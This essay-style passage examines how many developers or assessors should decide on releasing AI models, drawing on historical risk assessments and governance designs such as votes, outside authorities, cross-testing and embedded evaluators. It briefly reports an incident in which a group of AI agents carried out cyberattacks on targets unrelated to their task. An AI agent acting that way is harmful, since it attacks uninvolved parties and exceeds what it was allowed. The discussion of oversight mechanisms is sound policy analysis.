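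A joint project does not seem close. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president dismissed such cooperation in early October 2026. In November he announced joint guardrails with China, but those would leave each country's developers separate. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says both governments are increasing their oversight of AI. It argues that whether either takes full control depends on how that government perceives the risks and on possible leaps in AI development.

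If both countries consolidated, two national projects would remain. They would release the model worth −1 nearly twice as often as one joint project, but they would also miss fewer good releases. Merging them would therefore help most if harmful releases were more common than good ones, or did much more harm than good ones did good. But merging would leave no other developer able to correct the remaining project's mistakes.

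## Past cases of single and multiple risk assessors

No past decision closely resembles five companies deciding whether to publish a model's weights. But governments, companies and laboratories have had to estimate the risk of other disasters that had never happened. The records of a few such cases show who made the estimate, who could check it, and how it compared with what happened.

### The first atomic bomb

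In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, two of the project's leaders, agreed that year that they needed more experiments. The project still had no such measurements when it tested its first bomb in July 1945.

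Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946. They compared the energy fusion would add to the heated air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the loss was always greater. Where they lacked data, they assumed that fusion was about as likely as the size of the nuclei allowed. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the likelihood and found that it was lower. One of them, Alexander Zucker, noted that for security reasons nobody had told the experimenters directly what the data were for.

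The project's estimate was right, but the first measurements that tested it came years after the decision, from people who did not know they were testing it.

The best-known figure for the bomb test's risk of global catastrophe is probably not a real estimate. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found nothing in the 1946 report that would yield such a figure. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Scientific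 American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton regarded three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, almost none of whom knew that anyone was making the decision. A risk of that size amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

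### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos did worse with a later calculation. On March 1, 1954, it tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the designers' model left out the reactions of one, lithium-7, which turned out to contribute most of the energy. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) adds that the same mistake caused the next bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, to yield 11 megatons, about three times its predicted yield.

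Fallout from Bravo reached several inhabited atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, dispute the usual account that the surprising yield caused the fallout. They argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even at the predicted yield, because a bomb half as powerful produces a cloud of nearly the same size. Eleven days before the test, the designers had also sent its scientific leaders an upper limit of 15 megatons, which they did not expect but thought safety plans should allow for. The task force running the test planned to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led its scientific group, kept aircraft even further away, which may have saved lives.

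If so, the more harmful mistake was in predicting the fallout, and an earlier success had contributed to it. Before a 10-megaton test in 1952, planners moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. They also asked outside oceanographers and engineers whether the explosion could cause a tsunami. After the test, they found puzzlingly little fallout. Partly for that reason, and partly because budgets had shrunk, the planners of the 1954 tests decided they could leave the nearby islanders where they were.

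Los Alamos thus estimated the risk of igniting the atmosphere well but predicted Bravo's yield poorly, both without outside review. One difference is that Teller and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, while Bravo's designers gave their best guess. When the task force asked the designers for a maximum yield, the actual yield did not exceed their answer. A single assessor can therefore partly protect itself by asking how wrong its estimate might be, but only for dangers it has thought of.

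### NASA before Challenger

NASA had several estimates of the space shuttle's risk, but it did not combine them. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

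Estimates for the main engines alone also varied, and not only between engineers and managers.

| Who estimated the risk from the main engines | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Records of past rocket flights were available to check the managers' figure. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed. Feynman thought that a carefully built modern rocket might fail less than once in 100 flights, but probably not as rarely as once in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the rockets in Ullian's study had carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed flight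 was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights is 22 percent if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, but only 0.025 percent if it is 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, but the main engines never destroyed one. That record fits Marshall's estimate well, though an engine risk of 1 in 100 per flight would still have given about a one in four chance of no such loss, so the most pessimistic assessor was not necessarily the most accurate about every part of the shuttle.

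Even a simple average of the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000 would have helped. It is about 1 in 200, within a factor of three of the shuttle's eventual failure rate. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 3,100. But no rule required NASA's managers to give the engineers' estimates any weight, and some employees of AI companies now complain that no such rule binds their own executives.

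The managers also misread earlier successes, as the planners of Castle Bravo had. On previous flights, hot gas had worn away part of the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight, the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a warning. A seal in one of these joints later failed, which led to Challenger's destruction.

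### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

Adding assessors does not help much if they make the same mistakes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, three large rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, assessed the risk of securities backed by American home loans. All three gave their highest rating to many securities that later lost much of their value. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

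The agencies' errors were correlated partly because their models relied on similar data, from years in which American house prices had not fallen nationwide. The models therefore underestimated how many borrowers might default at the same time. The agencies also shared a financial incentive to be lenient, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency.

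Competition of this kind can raise ratings even if every agency is honest, because the most favourable of several ratings tends to be too high, as in the optimizer's curse. Many securities carried two or three ratings, which limited this effect. But the example shows that having several estimates can introduce bias instead of protecting against it when the party being assessed chooses the assessor.

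Investors could have checked the ratings, and a few studied the loans and bet against the securities. But most relied on the rating agencies, partly because financial regulations treated highly rated securities as safer. AI developers might similarly accept a model as safe because two or three outside testers had approved it, without asking whether the testers had used the same tests or depended on the model's developer for work.

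### Thalidomide and the American regulator

Thalidomide is the best-known case in which one more assessor prevented a great deal of harm. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and companies later sold it in dozens of countries. Taken early in pregnancy, it could cause severe birth defects, and it harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

An American company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. A British report of nerve damage in patients worried her, and she later asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects in late 1961, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. The review did not protect everyone, because the company had already given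 the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials. At least 17 children harmed by the drug were born in the United States.

The thalidomide case is weaker evidence for having many regulators than it first appears. West Germany and Britain did not then require a regulator to approve a new drug's safety before a company could sell it, so the manufacturer was in effect the assessor. Kelsey's refusal may be better evidence for giving someone the power to block a drug than for having many agencies.

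It also depended on a national regulator being able to protect its own population even when other countries' regulators chose differently. Suppose ten countries have regulators with independent errors, and each has a 15.9 percent chance of approving a harmful product. The table compares a drug, which harms people only in countries that approve it, with a model whose published weights would harm people everywhere after a single approval.

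| | Risk to each person: drug | Risk to each person: published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate regulators | 15.9% | 82.2% |
| One regulator for all ten countries | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Merging the drug regulators would leave each person's risk the same, but it would expose either everyone or no one. With separate regulators, an average of 1.6 countries would approve the drug, and the others could learn from what happened there. Kelsey learned this way from the report of nerve damage in Britain. If one of the ten regulators approved publishing the weights, the other nine's correct refusals would protect nobody, and no unexposed country would be left to learn from the mistake.

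A model that a company keeps on its own servers is more like the drug, because a government may be able to block access within its borders. But someone abroad could still use the model to attack computers in a country that had blocked it.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, dealt with a risk that one laboratory could impose on everyone. Critics feared that the LHC's collisions might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built the LHC, had five physicists review the question. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the collisions presented no danger. Its main argument was that cosmic rays, natural particles from space, had been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without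 destroying them.

Few people without ties to CERN could check this conclusion. Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites CERN's claim that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and suggests that most of the rest were their friends and acquaintances. Johnson describes all five reviewers as members of CERN's theory division, although the review lists one under a different institution.

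Johnson also objects that the reasons for confidence kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC might make one. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate, but in 2004 a leading physicist questioned the theory of evaporation. CERN then commissioned further work, which relied on observations of stars.

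This history could be a sign of bias, or of physicists improving an argument in response to criticism. Johnson says CERN stopped relying on evaporation, but Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate and treated the astronomical evidence as further support. John Ellis, one of the five, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion" in 2010. Johnson thinks this confirms that the reviewers weren't detached, though Ellis's stated reason was that every new worry came back to the argument from cosmic rays.

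An outsider, Kent, corrected an earlier review of a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The reviewers had calculated upper limits on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth, and wrote that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, that limit would allow for 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent criticised such wording, the reviewers withdrew it and said they considered their theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and Kent knew of no attempt to obtain authorisation again.

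### When the analysis may be wrong

Ord and colleagues use the collider reviews to make a more general argument. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives that chance on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report calculated a risk of one in a billion. Suppose its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the reported one. Checking the report's arithmetic would hardly change the total unless it also made a flaw less likely.

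Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if all journals' papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. One influential analysis for the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, far above the analysis's upper bound on the risk, about two in a billion per year.

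In 2005, after the Brookhaven collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. Part of the evidence was that the Earth had survived, but people could not have observed anything else, because nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the analysis and still found the risk to be less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion was right even though the original argument was flawed.

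The formula is hard to apply because it requires the probability of a disaster if the safety argument fails, which nobody knows. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent for expected deaths to stay within that limit. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without further argument, but someone who put it at one in a million would expect less than one death.

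Ord and colleagues say the argument does not forbid everything that can't be proven safe, such as dropping a pencil. Without a plausible mechanism for disaster, they reason, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one. They also limit the argument to risks estimated to be extremely small. If a developer estimates a 10 percent chance of disaster, a one in a million correction makes no practical difference.

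The argument gives a strong reason to want a second assessor who reasons differently when the reported risk is very small. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose a second argument reaches the same figure and has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Both arguments would be flawed in only one in a million cases, and the overall risk would fall from about one in a million to two in a billion. If the second assessor instead repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the risk would fall only to about one in two million.

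One organisation can supply several arguments itself. In a 2008 paper that CERN's reviewers relied on, Giddings and Mangano made three arguments. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made, and its survival would show that they are harmless. If they lost their charge as well, the survival of dense stars ruled out any that could consume the Earth quickly. But one author worked at CERN and the other was expecting to visit. If all three arguments relied on the same wrong assumption, they could have failed together.

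### How much these cases can support

These cases are few and all famous. Historians and journalists write more about failed predictions than about routine reviews that correctly approved something, so a list of well-known cases overstates how often assessors fail. It also makes their successes seem more dramatic than they usually are. Regulators have refused many drugs that would have done little harm or would have helped people, and few of those refusals are as well known as Kelsey's.

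In all three cases, the number of assessors may have mattered less than their incentives and legal powers. The United States was hurrying to build a usable hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union got ahead, and a second laboratory in the same hurry might have accepted the same fallout forecast. Rating agencies had a financial reason to be lenient, and they would still have had it if there had been ten of them. The American drug regulator had legal powers that many of its foreign counterparts lacked.

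Good outcomes are also weak evidence about extreme risks. The first nuclear test did not ignite the atmosphere and the LHC has not destroyed the Earth, but those outcomes would have been almost certain even if each had carried a one in a million chance of catastrophe. A better test would compare many ordinary decisions, such as those of American and European regulators on the same drugs, and count how often each regulator was wrong. Even that test would miss harm that a single approval can spread everywhere.

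## Arrangements that keep many estimates but make one decision

Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide could protect Americans even though other countries had allowed the drug, but a refusal to publish model weights protects people only if it applies to everyone who could publish them. The table lists four designs that use more than one assessor, of which only cross-testing leaves each developer free to act on its own conclusion.

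| Design | Who estimates | Who decides | What makes the decision binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among developers | Each developer | The developers together | A contract or a law |
| Outside authority | Several assessors chosen by the authority | The authority | A legal power to stop releases |
| Cross-testing | A developer and its rivals | The developer | Nothing |
| One project with separate teams or an outside panel | The teams or the panel | The teams, the panel or the project's head | The project's rules, or a law |

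### A binding vote among developers

In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium as an example of a group that overcame the unilateralist's curse by creating its own procedure. It held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines. They did this by consensus, without a vote or a law. But they had far less money at stake than AI developers do, so an agreement among developers would probably need penalties, such as the forfeited deposit that Tan proposes.

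Penalties work only if someone can detect a breach. Everyone can see when a company publishes weights, but a company could train a forbidden model in secret. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, for safety research and for serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every agreement to slow AI would need these audited reports, even one that doesn't mention computing power, because a company could otherwise break the agreement on hardware that nobody monitors.

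A developer outside the agreement is a harder problem. Suppose four developers agree to publish weights only if three of them approve, while a fifth acts on its own estimate. With independent errors, the four would approve a release worth −1 only 1.4 percent of the time, but because the fifth could release alone, the release would happen 17 percent of the time, slightly more often than if one decider acted for everybody. With two outsiders and a majority vote among the other three, it would happen 34 percent of the time.

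Bostrom and colleagues ask whether a party that will not accept the result of a vote should take part in it. In their example, five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project that affects the whole world. Four will accept a majority verdict, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that letting the fifth nation vote may be unfair, because it would influence the others without making the same sacrifice. Excluding it might also encourage nations to comply.

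For published weights, the outsider's vote makes no difference if a release still needs three approvals. If the outsider favours the release, it will publish anyway, and if it opposes the release, the other four still need three approvals among themselves. The vote matters for hosted models, where each additional release can add harm. If the outsider votes in favour, the other four need only two more approvals, and the chance that they join in a harmful release rises from 1.4 to 12.1 percent.

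The members could also agree that the limits lapse once an outsider has published equivalent weights. This would add little harm, since equivalent weights would already be public. It would be riskier to let the limits lapse when members merely expect an outsider to publish, because one member's mistaken forecast could then end the agreement.

### Who gets a vote

A vote among developers would leave the decision to companies that profit from releases. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Responding to a call for slower development from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A common slowdown could protect the lead of whichever company is ahead, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

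The developers may also be too optimistic as a group, because the laboratories that worried most may never have built a frontier model. Suppose eight laboratories could have built one, but the three with the most pessimistic outlooks didn't. If half of the variance in the laboratories' errors comes from lasting differences in outlook, the remaining five will overestimate the value of a release by 0.39 on average. Averaging their estimates won't remove this bias, but giving the other three laboratories a vote would.

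Bostrom and colleagues mention that the vote could instead go to everyone whose ability to evaluate the step passes some threshold. Somebody would have to set the threshold and test people against it, and could use that power to choose the result. Those able to take the step are often easy to identify, which is an advantage of limiting the vote to them.

People who would bear the consequences of a release have a claim to a say in the decision, even if they can't estimate whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. They can still judge how much risk is worth taking. An elected body could therefore decide how bad a disaster would be compared with the benefits of a release, and assessors could estimate how likely a disaster is. If a disaster would be 20 times as bad as a safe release would be good, the release should go ahead if the assessors' combined estimate is below about 4.8 percent.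 If a disaster would be 100 times as bad, the limit falls to about 1 percent. With an estimate of 3 percent, the release should therefore go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

### Using an objection to trigger a second review

The number of approvals to require depends on the stakes, but objections can lead to a second review instead of a rejection. With five independent assessors, requiring four approvals allows the harmful step 0.28 percent of the time and the good step 81.9 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the step goes ahead if all five approve, goes to a second panel of five if three or four approve, and is rejected otherwise. If the second panel has fresh evidence and decides by majority, the harmful step goes ahead 0.11 percent of the time and the good step 95.2 percent.

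This does better on both kinds of step, but it takes longer and may need ten assessors. It also depends on the second panel being independent of the first. If the second panel repeated all of the first panel's errors, the result would be the same as a simple majority vote, which allows the harmful step 3.1 percent of the time.

### An outside authority that draws on several assessors

A government could instead require every developer to get approval from one authority. A harmful release would then happen only if both a developer and the authority misjudged it. The table assumes that any of the five developers may apply, that the authority judges the release once, and that its assessors err independently of one another and of the developers.

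| Arrangement | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No authority; any developer may act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Authority relies on one assessor | 9.2% | 84.1% |
| Authority averages five assessors' estimates | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| The same, but pressure raises every assessor's estimate by 0.5 | 7.6% | 99.95% |

Judging each application from scratch would weaken the protection. An authority with one assessor would let the harmful step through 12 percent of the time instead of 9.2, because five applications would give it up to five chances to make a mistake. If the authority accepted each developer's own estimate, it would provide no protection.

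In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects an outcome close to the last row of the table. A safety case is a developer's argument that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. Under the plan Westover criticises, outside auditors who aren't convinced by the argument can make the developer halt until it has addressed their concerns. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgments with no principled basis, while under great pressure to let progress continue. Developers might then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval.

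If no safety case is convincing, a strict auditor would reject them all, so the main problem is the pressure on auditors. An authority could reduce that pressure by choosing and paying the assessors itself. The banks' choice of rating agencies shows why this matters. The authority could also collect each assessor's estimate separately and publish it, so that it would have to explain any decision to approve a model against most of its assessors' advice.

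Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that blocking a deployment doesn't prevent all the harm a developer can do, because thieves could steal its research and use it elsewhere. Westover compares requiring approval only at release to braking only when a car is near a cliff, which is dangerous if the brakes turn out to be weak. An authority could also require approval before training, but its assessors would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet and would presumably make larger errors.

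### Developers testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies published their results that August under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, though OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in tests for made-up facts, which reduced their false statements but also made them less useful.

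The exercise gave each company results from tests it had not designed, the kind of evidence most likely to reveal a blind spot. But the models were already on sale, and neither company gained any say over the other's releases. Anthropic's results also did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

Earlier testing would weaken the unilateralist's curse without removing it. Suppose each of five developers averages its own estimate with one from a separate tester, and all the errors are independent. The chance that someone releases the model worth −1 falls from 57.8 to 33.6 percent. This is still about twice the risk with a single decider, and it would be higher if a developer ignored its tester.

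Developers also control their rivals' access to their models. WIRED reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety evaluations, but nothing required it to.

Evaluators who work for neither company avoid some of these problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes that every frontier company give an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and, according to Amodei's *We Must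 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has since begun working with such evaluators.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed that month, also calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But Trump called it only "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An embedded evaluator who can report a danger but not stop a release has the same limitation as a rival that tests a model, but would usually find the danger sooner.

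Reports from outside evaluators could still change what other developers do. Amodei cites METR's investigation of an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. A company that did so would gain evidence about risk without having the accident itself. But if METR worked inside every company, anything it overlooked could mislead all of them.

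### Separate teams inside one project

A consolidated project could ask five teams to assess each release separately and follow the majority. Sah and Stiglitz argue that a central body is equivalent to a decentralised one only if it makes "hard and fast commitments not to intervene". The table shows how much that commitment matters, assuming that the project head's errors are independent of the teams' and that the head always uses any power to overrule them.

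| What the head may do | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the majority of teams decides | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Stop a release that the teams approve | 0.5% | 81.5% |
| Go ahead with a release that the teams reject | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Overrule the teams either way | 15.9% | 84.1% |

A project is more likely to allow the harmful step when its head can overrule only the teams' rejections than when the head decides everything alone, because approval from either the teams or the head is enough. Letting the head overrule only approvals makes the project more cautious, because both must then approve. That caution is worth its drawbacks if the harm could be very large.

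This suggests a narrower commitment than the one Sah and Stiglitz describe. The head would give up the power to start releases but keep the power to stop them, and so could still intervene in the cases that matter most for safety.

Even a commitment not to overrule the teams would be hard to keep, because the project's head could still cut a team's budget, replace its members or decide what evidence it sees. Teams could also lean towards approval without any order from above if people who approve releases tend to get promoted. To prevent this, the project would need to fix the teams' budgets and terms of office in advance and let someone else appoint their members.

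A technical lock could also help. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to split a cryptographic key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can unlock a file together, but any two learn nothing about the key. If each team held one share of the key to the model's weights, the head could not publish them without three teams' agreement. But the staff who train and run the model need an unlocked copy, and the head may be able to order them to make another.

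An external panel with a legal power to refuse would be harder to override. Its members could include people from outside frontier AI, which would correct the selection of optimists described above. But a secret government project could admit only people with security clearance, so the government would in effect choose the candidates. The panel would also need access to the model and money to test it, because adding members could not correct for misleading tests if they all saw only the project's own results.

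### Whether assessors should talk before they estimate

Each of these designs must specify whether the assessors discuss a release before giving their estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Those who saw other people's answers between rounds gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The truth was also less likely to be near the centre of their narrower range of answers.

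The students could exchange only numbers, not reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) tested real discussion with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants first answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

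In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that groups that communicated became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, because people with poor first answers tended to revise them more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group's average moved toward that person's answer, whether or not it was right. An assessment team that reports through a powerful head could easily have the same problem.

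These experiments support a fairly simple procedure, although they used questions with known answers, and AI assessors probably share more of their evidence than strangers at an event do. Each assessor records an estimate privately, discusses evidence and reasons in a small group, and then records a second estimate. The decision uses the second estimates, but keeping both sets would show how much the discussion changed them. If the estimates moved closer together although nobody had presented new evidence, the agreement would probably be worth little.

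A separate body of theory concerns how communication affects what a group investigates. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman models scientists who choose between an established method and a new one that may be better. Each uses the method that currently looks better and learns from their contacts' results. When the new method is better, communities with fewer connections take longer to settle on it but are more likely to do so. In a well-connected community, a few unlucky early results can lead everyone to abandon the new method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

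As a simplified example, suppose an established test detects a dangerous behaviour half the time, and a new test detects it 60 percent of the time. Five teams each try the new test ten times and abandon it if it succeeds less than half the time. If they pool all 50 results, there is a 5.7 percent chance that the new test looks worse and all five teams drop it. If they keep their results to themselves, each team has a 17 percent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all five do is about 1 in 8,000.

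Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that Zollman's effect occurs only in a narrow range of hard problems, those with few scientists, little data in each round and two methods that are almost equally good. Otherwise, communicating less mostly slows the community down. They caution against using Zollman's result to recommend that real scientists communicate less.

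Research on AI risk may well be one of the hard cases, since there are few developers and serious incidents are rare. But developers could share all their results and still keep a promising test from being abandoned, by agreeing that one team will continue using the less popular method. A consolidated project might do this more easily than separate companies, because it could assign the work. Zollman's argument therefore supports varied testing more than it supports withholding results. It is also less relevant to the final decision on a release that can't be undone.

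Bostrom and colleagues give other reasons why sharing may not be enough. The parties may not know who else can take the step, communication takes time, and disagreements often persist after everyone has the same facts. Sometimes the information is also dangerous to share. An assessor who discovers how to make a model design a pathogen can't safely send the instructions to every developer, and would have to share only the conclusion or let a few trusted people check the details.

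### Competition law and secrecy

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer customers, which a binding vote on releases would do. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged harm is to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

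The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another way to organise safety talks.

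Lawyers disagree about how much safety work AI companies can already do together under existing law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law allows more than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents differing views on whether ordinary antitrust principles can distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion, or whether companies need clearer guidance.

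The designs probably differ in how exposed they are to competition law. Sharing test results on a dangerous ability limits nobody's products, while an agreement among five rivals not to release a model limits all of them and could be used to keep prices high. If a public authority refuses the release instead, the companies haven't agreed on anything among themselves. This is a practical reason to give the decision to a government even if developers would vote sensibly. A full merger would avoid the need for an agreement between rivals, but it would normally face its own competition review.

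Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, since a useful estimate may reveal how advanced a company's models are. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of the company's progress in November 2026, he wrote that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). An auditor who could see every company's data and published only a verdict would reveal less, but other assessors could not check the auditor's reasoning.

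### Common limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also describes competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power, so the plan would keep companies separate under common rules.

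The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 8 on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss:

loss = ln(perplexity)

A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 2.08, and lower values of either mean better predictions. Pachocki suggested basing the limits on the loss after pretraining (the first stage of training) and other measurements.

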